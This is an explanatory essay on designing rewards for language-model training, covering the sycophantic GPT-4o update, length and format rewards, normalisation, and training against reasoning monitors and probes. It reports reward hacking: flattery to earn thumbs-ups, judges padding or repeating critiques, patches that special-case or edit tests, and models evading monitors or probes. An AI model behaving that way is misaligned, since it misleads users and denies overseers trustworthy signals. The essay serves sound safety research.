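| Clicks and time spent | Use brings in revenue | People may return to what helps them |

Only a term added as evidence of quality has to pass the informativeness test. An objective term measures something else the company wants. For example, a company that pays for computing wants to save tokens even if the token count isn't evidence of quality. If a right answer earns 1, and the company would give up two percentage points of accuracy to save 1,000 tokens, the reward should fall by 0.02 for every 1,000 tokens used.

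This exemption holds only if the metric measures what the designer wants. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. One model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its English sentences scored 0.99 for readability. The score was only evidence of the readable Japanese that the designers wanted.

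### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. OpenAI considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had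 been limiting sycophancy. Memory also sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users to compare it with the existing version, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the evaluations used in release decisions measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

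The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward. Its measures included side-by-side preferences, usage, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on the feedback measure whether or not its answers are more helpful.

OpenAI had begun the release on a Thursday, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions early. It also said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

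An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Flattery may be less effective at earning long-term satisfaction, but that measure is also an evidence term and would have to pass the same test.

Neither account establishes that the thumbs data caused the change. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. It does not report the weights, a training run without the new reward, or measurements of sycophancy before and after. In the shorter account, OpenAI also says it already used thumbs data to teach its models, so it is unclear how much was new. The claim that the primary signal was weakened could mean either that OpenAI gave it a smaller weight or that the new signals outweighed it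 at its old weight.

### How a modest weight reverses a ranking

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward but 0.5 lower on the thumbs data. If the thumbs score is added to the reward with weight w, the honest answer leads by 0.2 − 0.5w, so any weight above 0.4 reverses the ranking.

Flattery becomes more common well before that point. With a KL penalty β of 0.1 and a policy that starts evenly split, the share of honest answers is 88 percent when w is 0, 62 percent when w is 0.3, 38 percent when w is 0.5, and 5 percent when w is 1.

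OpenAI says that each of its changes looked beneficial on its own. Combined, they could still reverse the ranking of two answers. If the honest answer leads by 0.2, the thumbs data reduces that lead by 0.15, and another change reduces it by 0.1, then either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but both together put it 0.05 behind.

The thumbs data can do this even if it is informative on average. Suppose that on nine prompts in ten there is nothing to flatter, and the thumbs data favours the better answer by 0.3. On the tenth, it favours the worse answer by 0.5. Its average across all prompts is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22 in favour of the better answer, so a designer who checked only the average would keep it. But a policy can respond differently to different prompts, so it can learn to flatter only where flattery raises the reward. Holmström's best contract could avoid this by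 using the thumbs data only where it is good evidence, which a fixed weight cannot do.

### Length and format

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe length as the most commonly exploited feature of writing. Raters find complex answers hard to judge and often treat length as a sign of thoroughness, and reward models learn the same preference. The survey cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that answers grew longer during training and that length accounted for a large part of the apparent gains. Zheng and colleagues found that process reward models gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

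A trainer can correct such a bias by deducting points for length. Length is then informative because, like the easiness of a worker's task, it explains some of the error in another signal. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for every extra 100 words, regardless of content. Deducting the same amount removes the error. But the deduction has to be accurate, because the policy controls the length of its answers, whereas a worker does not control how easy the task is. If the trainer deducts 0.15, padding still raises the reward by 0.05 per 100 words. If the trainer deducts 0.25, the policy gains by cutting useful text worth less than 0.05 per 100 words.

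Format is easier to reward because a program can check it exactly. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to use software tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for putting each part of the output in its proper place. Over 100 steps of GRPO, the share of outputs with the right format rose from 4.7 to 76.3 percent, and accuracy rose from 17.9 to 30.2 percent. A format reward can also guide a policy early in training, because outputs can earn different format rewards even when none of them makes the right call.

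The same researchers trained models on maths with one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit on 85.6 percent of its attempts at problems from AIME, a hard maths competition. Training with GRPO reduced this to 2.1 percent, but accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 percent. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 3.4 points on three of the other four tests. These figures compare the trained model with the original, not with one trained for accuracy alone, so the length reward may have reduced accuracy by more than they show.

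Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to get than the accuracy reward. Another, simpler reason is that with a weight of w on length, exceeding the limit increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than w. That is impossible at a weight of 1 and requires a gain of more than 50 percentage points at 0.5. At 0.25 the threshold falls to 25 points, and the model did exceed the limit more often on AIME. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised AIME accuracy to 53.3 percent, with 29.2 percent of answers over the limit.

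For programming problems, the researchers added a reward for code that runs without errors. Under GRPO, this reduced the share of programs with errors from 21 to 14 percent, averaged here over four test sets. The average share of test cases passed rose only from 60.9 to 61.9 percent. The added reward therefore works for a designer who wants fewer crashes, but it did little to help the policy find correct solutions.

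### A reward for finding every fault

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained judge models to critique two answers and choose the better one. A judge with only two options can easily choose correctly for bad reasons. In their tests of existing models, 20 to 30 percent of correct choices typically came with flawed critiques. They therefore added a reward for making the same criticisms as a human reviewer.

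The first measure of the judge's critiques was recall, the share of the human's criticisms that the judge also makes. On 49 labelled examples, with Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing the critiques, recall identified sound critiques with 94 percent accuracy, better than any alternative tested. But when recall was used as a reward, the judge learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark scores fell even as its reward rose.

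Extra critiques can raise recall but cannot lower it. Suppose a human reviewer makes four criticisms. A judge that writes four critiques, three of which match, has 75 percent recall. A judge that writes 20 and covers all four has 100 percent recall, although 16 of its critiques match nothing. The researchers switched to F1, which also depends on the share of the judge's critiques that match. F1 is 0.75 for the first judge and 0.33 for the second.

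With longer training, the judge learned to exploit F1 as well, by repeating identical critiques. Its outputs became very long and its choices less accurate, while its reward for critiques kept rising. If the comparison model counts every copy as a match, repeating one good critique 12 more times raises the first judge's F1 from 0.75 to 0.83. The researchers then instructed the comparison model to check for repetition first.

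The reward for critiques was still worth including, because it raised the average score on seven benchmarks by about two points, from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. The second figure is the average of the seven scores listed in the paper, although the paper gives 64.8 percent for the full method.

### Normalising rewards together or separately

The weights a trainer assigns to rewards may not match their actual influence on training. GRPO usually adds the rewards together and then divides by the standard deviation of the total. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the resulting advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1 and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the second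 reward determines nearly all of the advantage.

A trainer can instead divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together. In this example, both correlations become 0.71. Liu and colleagues do the same in GDPO and then rescale the total across the whole batch.

Switching between the two methods can change which answer gets the higher reward. In the flattery example, separate normalisation multiplies the critical weight of 0.4, above which flattery wins, by the standard deviation of the thumbs data and divides it by that of the primary reward. If these standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.2, the critical weight rises to 1. If they are 0.25 and 0.5, it falls to 0.2.

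Most of the experiments favour separate normalisation. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models to translate into Japanese and used GPT-4o-mini to compare their translations with those of the untrained models. The trained models won 69 to 89 percent of the comparisons with separate normalisation, and 36 to 66 percent with joint normalisation. In the tool-calling experiment, GDPO raised correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent and accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent, averaged over five runs. Its advantage on maths was less consistent. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, accuracy was 2.9 points higher than with GRPO on AIME, but slightly lower on two of the other four tests.

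*Two is better than one*, a 2026 study of a small Qwen model, found that accuracy peaked early and then gradually declined under joint normalisation but stayed at its peak under separate normalisation. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), separate normalisation helped improve both an image generator's faithfulness to the prompt and its human-preference score, although training on either reward alone had made the other worse. By contrast, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training with one or a few graphics processors, lists GDPO as an idea that failed.

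Liu and colleagues argue that joint normalisation discards information. Suppose two outputs each face two pass-or-fail checks, and the first output fails both. Joint normalisation gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second output passes one check or both. Separate normalisation gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second output passes both, so the better result has a larger effect.

They also claim that normalising the two rewards separately preserves differences between three outputs with equal totals, where two pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. But the normalised rewards cancel exactly, so every output has an advantage of zero. Their count of distinct advantage values also doesn't measure useful information, because adding a coin toss to the reward would increase the count too.

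Leaving out the division by the standard deviation altogether was worse in the tool-calling experiment, where none of the outputs had the right format. One possible reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When all the tool calls in a group are equally bad, the division enlarges the differences in format reward. Without it, those differences stay small compared with the differences in groups where correctness varies.

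Separate normalisation gives rewards equal influence regardless of how informative they are. Suppose two rewards respond equally to quality but have noise with standard deviations of 1 and 5. Weighting them by sensitivity times precision gives a ratio of 25 to 1. Joint normalisation leaves the ratio at 1 to 1, and separate normalisation makes it about 5 to 1 if most of the variation is noise. Separate normalisation is better than joint normalisation in this case, but it would also give a coin toss as much influence as an accurate test.

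Separate normalisation also discards how much a difference in an objective term is worth. In a group of two outputs, lengths of 990 and 1,010 tokens produce the same normalised length rewards as lengths of 500 and 1,500. But a company that pays by the token saves fifty times as much by choosing the shorter output in the second group as in the first.

### Caps and constraints

A designer can limit an auxiliary term so that it cannot outweigh the primary reward. If the thumbs data can change the total by at most 0.1, it cannot reverse a lead of 0.2 on the primary reward, but it can still decide between answers that the primary reward rates almost equally. The 4,000-token reward has a similar limit, because it is the same for an answer of 3,900 tokens as for one of 500, so shortening an answer further does not increase it. But normalisation can undo a cap when all the answers in a group tie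 on the primary reward, just as it can undo the limits that Tao and colleagues put on their reward model.

With a constraint, the designer sets a limit and the trainer adjusts the weight to meet it. For example, to hold the average length to at most 1,000 tokens, the trainer raises the length penalty while the average is over the limit and lowers it, stopping at zero, while the average is under. The penalty then corresponds to a multiplier in the employer's problem, since it measures how much the primary reward would rise if the limit were loosened slightly.

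Suppose a policy can write answers of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, which are right 70, 80 and 84 percent of the time. A fixed penalty per token makes the 1,000-token answer best only if the penalty is between 0.04 and 0.20 per 1,000 tokens. The designer would have to find that range by trial and error, and it would move as the policy improved. A limit of 1,000 tokens produces the same answer without a search. But if the designer knows what each token costs, a fixed penalty equal to that cost is better, because it also rewards savings below the limit.

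A trainer could treat user feedback the same way, by requiring the thumbs-up rate to stay above a minimum instead of maximizing it. Suppose honest answers get a thumbs-up 30 percent of the time and flattering ones 80 percent. A minimum of 25 percent lets the policy answer honestly every time, while a minimum of 40 percent forces it to flatter in at least one answer in five.

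## Which signals lose their information once they are rewarded?

A thumbs-up is weaker evidence of a helpful answer after a policy has learned to earn it by flattery. Holmström's theorem does not cover this change because it assumes that the probability of each signal under each action is fixed. Many agents can raise a signal without changing the action, and they have more reason to do so when the signal has more weight in the reward. Even a globally informative signal, which separates the intended action from every alternative, may lose this property once it is part of the reward.

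### How inflation reduces precision

Suppose, in an invented model, that a grader gives the score

score = action + w·γ + noise

where w is the score's weight in the reward and γ is the agent's *gaming ability*, meaning how cheaply it can raise the score without changing the action. The middle term follows if raising the score by b costs the agent b²/(2γ). The agent gains w·b from the inflation, so its best choice is b = w·γ.

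Suppose gaming ability has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1. The trainer cannot observe gaming ability, so differences in it act as extra noise. The precision of the score as a measure of the action is then 1/(1 + 3w²), which falls from 1 at a weight of w = 0 to 0.57 at w = 0.5 and 0.25 at w = 1.

The trainer now adds a set of tests. The agent cannot inflate the test score, which also has a noise variance of 1. The trainer weights the grader's score by w and the test score by 1 − w, so one more unit of care raises the reward by 1 for any w.

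| Weight on grader | Grader's precision | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

If the agent could not inflate the score, equal weights would be best and reduce the variance to 0.5. With inflation, they reduce it only to 0.69. A trainer who notices the grader's lower precision will lower the grader's weight, which reduces the inflation and restores some of the precision. Repeated adjustments settle at a weight of about 0.40, where the weights match the precision they produce. But the best weight is 0.36, because lowering the weight also makes the grader more precise. At any weight above 0.63, the trainer would do better to use the tests alone.

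The informativeness principle still holds in this model because gaming adds only 3w⁴ to the variance. When the weight w is small enough, this is negligible compared with the benefit of a second signal, so the grader should always get some weight, though perhaps not much. If the agent is penalized a tenth as much for inflation, as it might be under a much weaker KL penalty, the best weight falls to 0.11 and the variance falls only to 0.85.

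Precision falls because gaming ability varies. If inflation raised the score of every output in a GRPO group by the same amount, subtracting the group average would remove it. The inflation would remain in an audit of the finished model, because an audit measures how good the model is rather than comparing its outputs. If gaming ability averages 2 and the grader's weight is 0.36, the score overstates the model's work by 0.72 on average.

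### Less weight than a forecaster would give

Economists have studied the same problem in credit scoring. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) gives the example of a consumer who spreads spending over several credit cards. This lowers the share of available credit they use, which improves their score but does not make them less likely to default.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, separate an agent's natural action, which is what the agent would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, from its gaming ability. As the incentive to take higher actions grows, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In a later paper, Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should then give the data. The agent produces

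x = η + m·β·γ

where η is the natural action, β is the weight on the data and m is how easily agents in general can manipulate it. The decision-maker wants a decision as close as possible to η.

In the paper's main example, η and γ are uncorrelated, and their variances and m all equal 1. The errors in the table are calculated here from the paper's formula.

| Rule | Weight on the data | Average squared error |
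|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Forecast from data collected before the rule | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Before the rule takes effect, x equals η exactly, so a naive forecaster gives x full weight. Agents respond by manipulating x, and the forecasts become no more accurate than forecasts that ignore the data. If the forecaster re-estimates the weight from the new data, it drops to 0.5. Agents then manipulate x less, so the next estimate rises to 0.8, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.68.

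A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data as it stands, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm. The lower weight also reduces manipulation, and the resulting gain in information outweighs the harm. Holmström's small adjustment likewise has a first-order gain and a second-order loss, but here the reasoning favours using a signal less.

The decision-maker has to stick to the lower weight. When the weight is 0.59, the data would justify 0.74, so the decision-maker is constantly tempted to raise it. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank competing with others may be unable to resist, because it would lose out to banks that used the data fully. A trainer can resist more easily, since the policy responds only to that trainer's reward. But a trainer who routinely refits a reward model to the latest outputs, and gives it the weight its accuracy seems to justify, will tend towards the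 equivalent of 0.68.

Most of the benefit in this example comes from re-estimating the weight, which cuts the error from 1 to 0.32. When η and γ are uncorrelated, the best weight is always at least about 79 percent of the weight that re-estimation settles on. The discount can matter much more when agents with low natural actions are also the best at gaming. In one extreme case, re-estimation is barely more accurate than ignoring the data, while the best rule is almost perfectly accurate.

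These results assume that the decision-maker uses a linear rule and cares only about accuracy. Frankel and Kartik note that a college might value the ability to prepare for a test, which would justify giving the test more weight. Wanting to encourage higher actions for their own sake could also justify more weight. A decision-maker who also dislikes manipulation should reduce the weight further. Trainers usually dislike it, because the policy that learns to inflate a score is the product they are making.

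None of this explains why real contracts often omit a measure altogether. Allen and Gale (1992), in *Measurement Distortion and Missing Contingencies in Optimal Contracts*, try to explain such omissions, for example why payments on financial securities typically do not depend on accounting information. Their theory assumes that people can manipulate the measurements and that the parties to a contract do not fully know each other's type. In the models above, manipulation alone only reduced a signal's weight, so the case for leaving a signal out of a training reward needs more than manipulation. The trainer might, for example, need the signal for another purpose.

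### Graders that read a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, and a grader can read this *chain of thought*. It can also examine the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. This is usually done with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect some property in the activations. Either source can add information to the test results. For example, two patches may both pass, but the model may have written that it intended to cheat on one of them.

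Researchers have found that training a model against a grader of this kind can make the grader less reliable.

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 recommend keeping the chain of thought out of the reward. OpenAI proposes hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models do not learn to evade monitoring of it, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

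Under these guidelines, the reasoning can still be used for monitoring. OpenAI recommends a live monitoring system that can alert a person and automatically pause a run. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own monitors examine the model's tool use and whatever reasoning is available. The graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. A trainer can therefore punish cheating that shows in the model's actions and keep the reasoning as a held-out signal, which can stop a run but never affects the policy's reward.

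### Training against probes that keep changing

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) tests whether a trainer can reward a signal from a model's activations and still use the activations for an audit. The researchers trained models to be less harmful or more honest, using probes as the only alignment signal.

For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that readily comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose tendency to refuse they had removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. At each step, the model answered 16 prompts, and the probes scored the activations behind each token. The researchers then adjusted the model to lower those scores, with a KL penalty to preserve its behaviour on ordinary requests. They followed the gradient of the probe's score directly through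 the network instead of using reinforcement learning, so each update had much more precise information about what to change than a single reward would provide.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers kept the probes frozen. In another, they continued training the probes after every model update, using the current model's activations on the same labelled examples. They tried single probes and sets of 16, where a set flags a token if any of its probes does.

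With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially. Honesty, measured by whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. A frozen probe is like the naive forecaster, who relies on a relationship from before the rule took effect, and updating the probe is like re-estimating that relationship.

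After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes and tested whether these could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
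| Trained against one updated probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Trained against 16 updated probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The new probes were nearly as accurate as before, at 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The researchers take this as evidence against the view that developers should never train on the tools they use to inspect a model. The result shows at least that training on one probe need not destroy the information that another could use.

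The models trained against frozen probes remained harmful, but new probes did equally well on them. A new probe's high AUROC therefore shows that the activations still contain the information, even when the original probe no longer detects it, but not that training improved the model's behaviour. An auditor needs labelled examples to fit a new probe, and has to know that the old one has stopped working.

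The main test also used examples from the datasets that had supplied the probes' training data, rather than the trained models' own misbehaviour. Harmfulness remained detectable on three further datasets, with an AUROC of at least 0.91. But on the prompts used to measure honesty under pressure, a new probe reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 would therefore be overconfident in situations where the model was under pressure to lie.

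In one of the paper's examples, the trained Llama model was asked how to make a bomb and gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish. A new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", which the researchers take as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. But the probe might also score the word highly because it partly responds to alarming words, regardless of how they are used, which is another reason for caution.

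The models explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful prompts, and many of their responses were disrupted text, particularly from Mistral. The probes had penalised harmful content without specifying what should replace it. The honesty training did not have this problem, and the answers stayed coherent.

Training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, on models far smaller than frontier models, and the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation. They tested whether probes could still read the activations, not whether a person could still rely on the written reasoning. The result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's guideline, but it weakens the case for a general ban on rewarding internal signals, provided that the trainer keeps updating the probe with trustworthy labels.

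### Reward the signal or keep it for the audit

A signal kept out of the reward does not directly improve the policy. Its value depends on what the trainer does when it reveals a fault. Suppose one training run in five produces a model with a serious fault, and a held-out signal detects 90 percent of faulty models and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. If the trainer discards every flagged model and starts again, 2.6 percent of the models that pass are faulty, and each accepted model takes an average of 1.28 runs.

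Suppose instead that the trainer puts the signal in the reward, and that this removes the fault half the time and otherwise leaves it in place but undetectable. The trainer then needs only one run per model, but 10 percent of the models are faulty. To do better than the audit, training against the signal must leave fewer than about 13 percent of the faults in place. The updated probes might meet that standard for some faults, but the experiment does not measure this.

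The comparison favours the audit partly because it assumes that each new run has an independent chance of producing a sound model. If the same training data produce the same fault every time, discarding models doesn't help, and the trainer has to find the cause. Rewarding the signal may then be the better option, especially if the audit can use another independent signal.

A held-out signal also costs money to collect. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI expects its teams to pause any activity that triggers an alert about a critical security boundary unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so false alarms can also delay training.

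A signal can become less informative even if it is kept out of the reward, because rewarding only the final answer still changes the reasoning that leads to it. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it evaluates how reliably monitors detect unsafe behaviour during training and before deployment. The auditor therefore has to check the audit signal too, even if nobody has trained on it.

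A held-out signal can also lose information without entering the reward, if the trainer uses it to choose between models. Suppose ten versions of a model differ in true quality with a variance of 1, and the audit measures each with an independent error that also has a variance of 1. If the trainer releases the version with the highest audit score, that score will be about 2.2 above the average of all versions, but the model's true quality will be only 1.1 above it, so half of the apparent gain is error. To find out how good the chosen version is, the trainer needs a measurement that wasn't used to choose it.

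## How can a designer test whether a signal belongs in the reward?

Holmström's condition suggests a test that a designer can run before changing the reward. The designer collects attempts of known quality and checks whether the candidate signal helps tell good ones from bad, given the signals already in the reward. If it does, the designer repeats the check on a policy trained against the signal, then compares training runs with and without it. This procedure is an inference from the theorem.

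### Which behaviours to compare

The designer first lists the behaviours that the signal should tell apart, including known reward hacks. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues sort hacks into four levels by what the policy exploits. The bug-fix examples here are invented.

| Level | What the policy exploits | Example in bug fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to score well | A careless patch with a polished explanation |
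| Representation | Shortcuts that score the same as real work | Special-casing the tests |
| Evaluator | Blind spots of a particular judge | A comment claiming that an expert approved the patch |
| Environment | Tests, logs and tools | Editing the test files |

Each comparison needs its own test. Suppose the designer labels 500 careful patches and 500 faulty ones, 450 of them careless and 50 special-cased. At the rates used earlier, 70 percent of the careful patches get good style marks but only 43 percent of the faulty ones do, so style looks informative. But special-cased patches also get good marks 70 percent of the time, so style doesn't distinguish them from careful ones. This is not visible in the pooled figure because careless patches outnumber special-cased ones nine to one.

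A random sample of attempts rarely contains enough hacks. If one patch in a thousand is special-cased, 1,000 attempts will contain about one. The designer can write more hacks by hand or prompt a model to cheat. Oversampling a behaviour does not distort the comparison, because likelihood ratios do not depend on how common each behaviour is.

A hack that is rare at the start of training may still matter later. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that wrong rewards for very unlikely outputs barely affect training. But the result holds for a fixed length of training, and the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that length grows.

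### Labels to trust

The labels should come from a source that the designer trusts more than any of the signals, such as engineers who study each patch at length. They cannot come from the signals themselves. If the designer labelled a patch "careful" whenever it passed the tests, the tests would predict the labels perfectly, and a reviewer's rating could not improve the prediction.

Random mistakes in the labels only make a real effect harder to see, but mistakes that the labellers share with the candidate signal are more dangerous because they can create a false one. If labellers and reviewer both favour clear explanations, approval will predict the labels even when it has nothing to do with care. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that labellers may choose options that only appear to match their intent. A stronger judge model is a cheaper source of labels, but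 *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which compares cheap judges with a stronger one, cautions that agreement with the stronger judge does not establish correctness.

### A thousand labelled patches

In the bug-fix example, suppose the designer has labelled 500 careful and 500 careless patches, and each signal occurs at exactly its expected rate.

| | Careful | Careless | Share careful |
|---|---|---|---|
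| Tests pass, reviewer approves | 280 | 100 | 74% |
| Tests pass, reviewer rejects | 120 | 100 | 55% |
| Tests fail, reviewer approves | 70 | 150 | 32% |
| Tests fail, reviewer rejects | 30 | 150 | 17% |

Among patches with the same test result, those the reviewer approves are more likely to have been written with care, so the reviewer is informative. The reviewer who misreports the test result 10 percent of the time fails this check. Whether or not that reviewer approves, the probability of care is 67 percent after a pass and 25 percent after a failure.

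The shares depend on the mix of patches. If only one patch in ten were careful, a patch that passed would have a 24 percent chance of being careful with approval and a 12 percent chance without it. In both mixes, the odds that a passing patch is careful are 7/3 times as high with approval as without it.

### Measuring what the signal adds

With several signals, or signals that take many values, a table of counts soon becomes too sparse. The designer can instead fit two regressions:

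log odds of care = a + b·pass

log odds of care = a + b·pass + c·approval

The two models are nested, meaning that the larger contains every term of the smaller. If approval adds nothing, c is zero. Here c is 0.85, the natural logarithm of 7/3. The usual test statistic, twice the gain in log-likelihood, is 35.1. With an uninformative signal, it would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. If a random tenth of the labels were wrong, the statistic would fall to about 21.

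The regression should also allow a signal to mean different things after a pass and after a failure. In the earlier example about length, long patches suggested carelessness if they passed the tests and care if they failed. With 500 patches of each kind, the statistic is 13 if we add only length, and 66 if we also add the product of length and the test result.

Conditional mutual information measures the same gain without assuming a regression formula. It is how much the reviewer's verdict reduces uncertainty about care, on average, when the test result is already known. It equals zero exactly when the signal is uninformative in Holmström's sense. In a balanced sample, there is one bit of uncertainty about care, of which the tests remove 0.125 bits and the reviewer another 0.025. Estimates from a finite sample come out above zero even for a useless signal, especially one with many possible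 values, so the designer should check the gain on attempts not used to fit the model.

Employers who select staff by testing use a similar measure called incremental validity, which is the improvement in predicting job performance when they add a new test to the ones they already use. A common way to measure it is to compare the multiple correlation before and after adding the test. The multiple correlation is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the predictors. In the bug-fix example, adding the reviewer to the tests raises it from 0.41 to 0.44. Adding the reviewer who misreports the tests leaves it at 0.41.

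About 220 labelled patches would give the designer a four-in-five chance of detecting the real reviewer's contribution. The barely informative reviewer, who approves 51 percent of careful patches and 50 percent of careless ones, would require about 94,000, though missing so small a benefit would hardly matter. A small sample can still miss a useful signal, so the designer should look at the range of effect sizes consistent with the data as well as whether the result is significant.

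Attempts at the same bug also resemble one another, and GRPO compares an attempt only with others for the same prompt. If careful patches and approvals are both more common on easy bugs, approval can predict care across the whole sample without helping to identify the more careful of two patches for the same bug. The designer can control for this by giving each bug its own constant in the regression.

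### Testing again on a trained policy

Suppose the designer adds approval to the reward, and training raises the approval rate to 90 percent for both careful and careless patches. In a new sample of 500 of each kind, the reviewer approves 360 careful and 180 careless patches among those that pass. A passing patch is then 67 percent likely to be careful whether or not the reviewer approves it, and a failing patch is 25 percent likely to be careful either way, so approval no longer adds evidence of care. If the policy still wrote both kinds equally often, keeping approval in the reward at a weight of ½ would raise the number of patches needed for an accurate gradient from 500 to about 556.

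The test on the original policy could not have revealed this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the same kind of decline in a small simulation. The reward model ranks the starting policy's outputs accurately, but its accuracy falls quickly as the policy changes, and the true reward rises and then drops. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on outputs near the current policy brings the policy close to optimal in three rounds.

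*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* repeated the check during training by having a panel of stronger judges rescore the policy's answers every 25 steps. When GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, its scores rose sharply while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the two sets of scores stayed close. The panel rejected between 15 and 28 percent of the criteria that this judge newly credited, with no upward trend. Errors at a steady rate make the reward less accurate, but a rising rate would suggest that the policy was learning to produce them.

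For an early warning, a designer can train a trial policy on the candidate signal alone with a weak KL penalty. If the signal still separates good attempts from bad afterward, it will probably do so in a milder run too. If the signal fails this test, the designer at least has examples of new hacks to add to the list.

### Does accuracy before training predict results after it?

In early studies, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark did not reliably predict the policy it would produce, so it could not replace repeated testing. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, scores on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with results after training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation, with similarly accurate reward models leading to different policies.

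Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench in which a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. They also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

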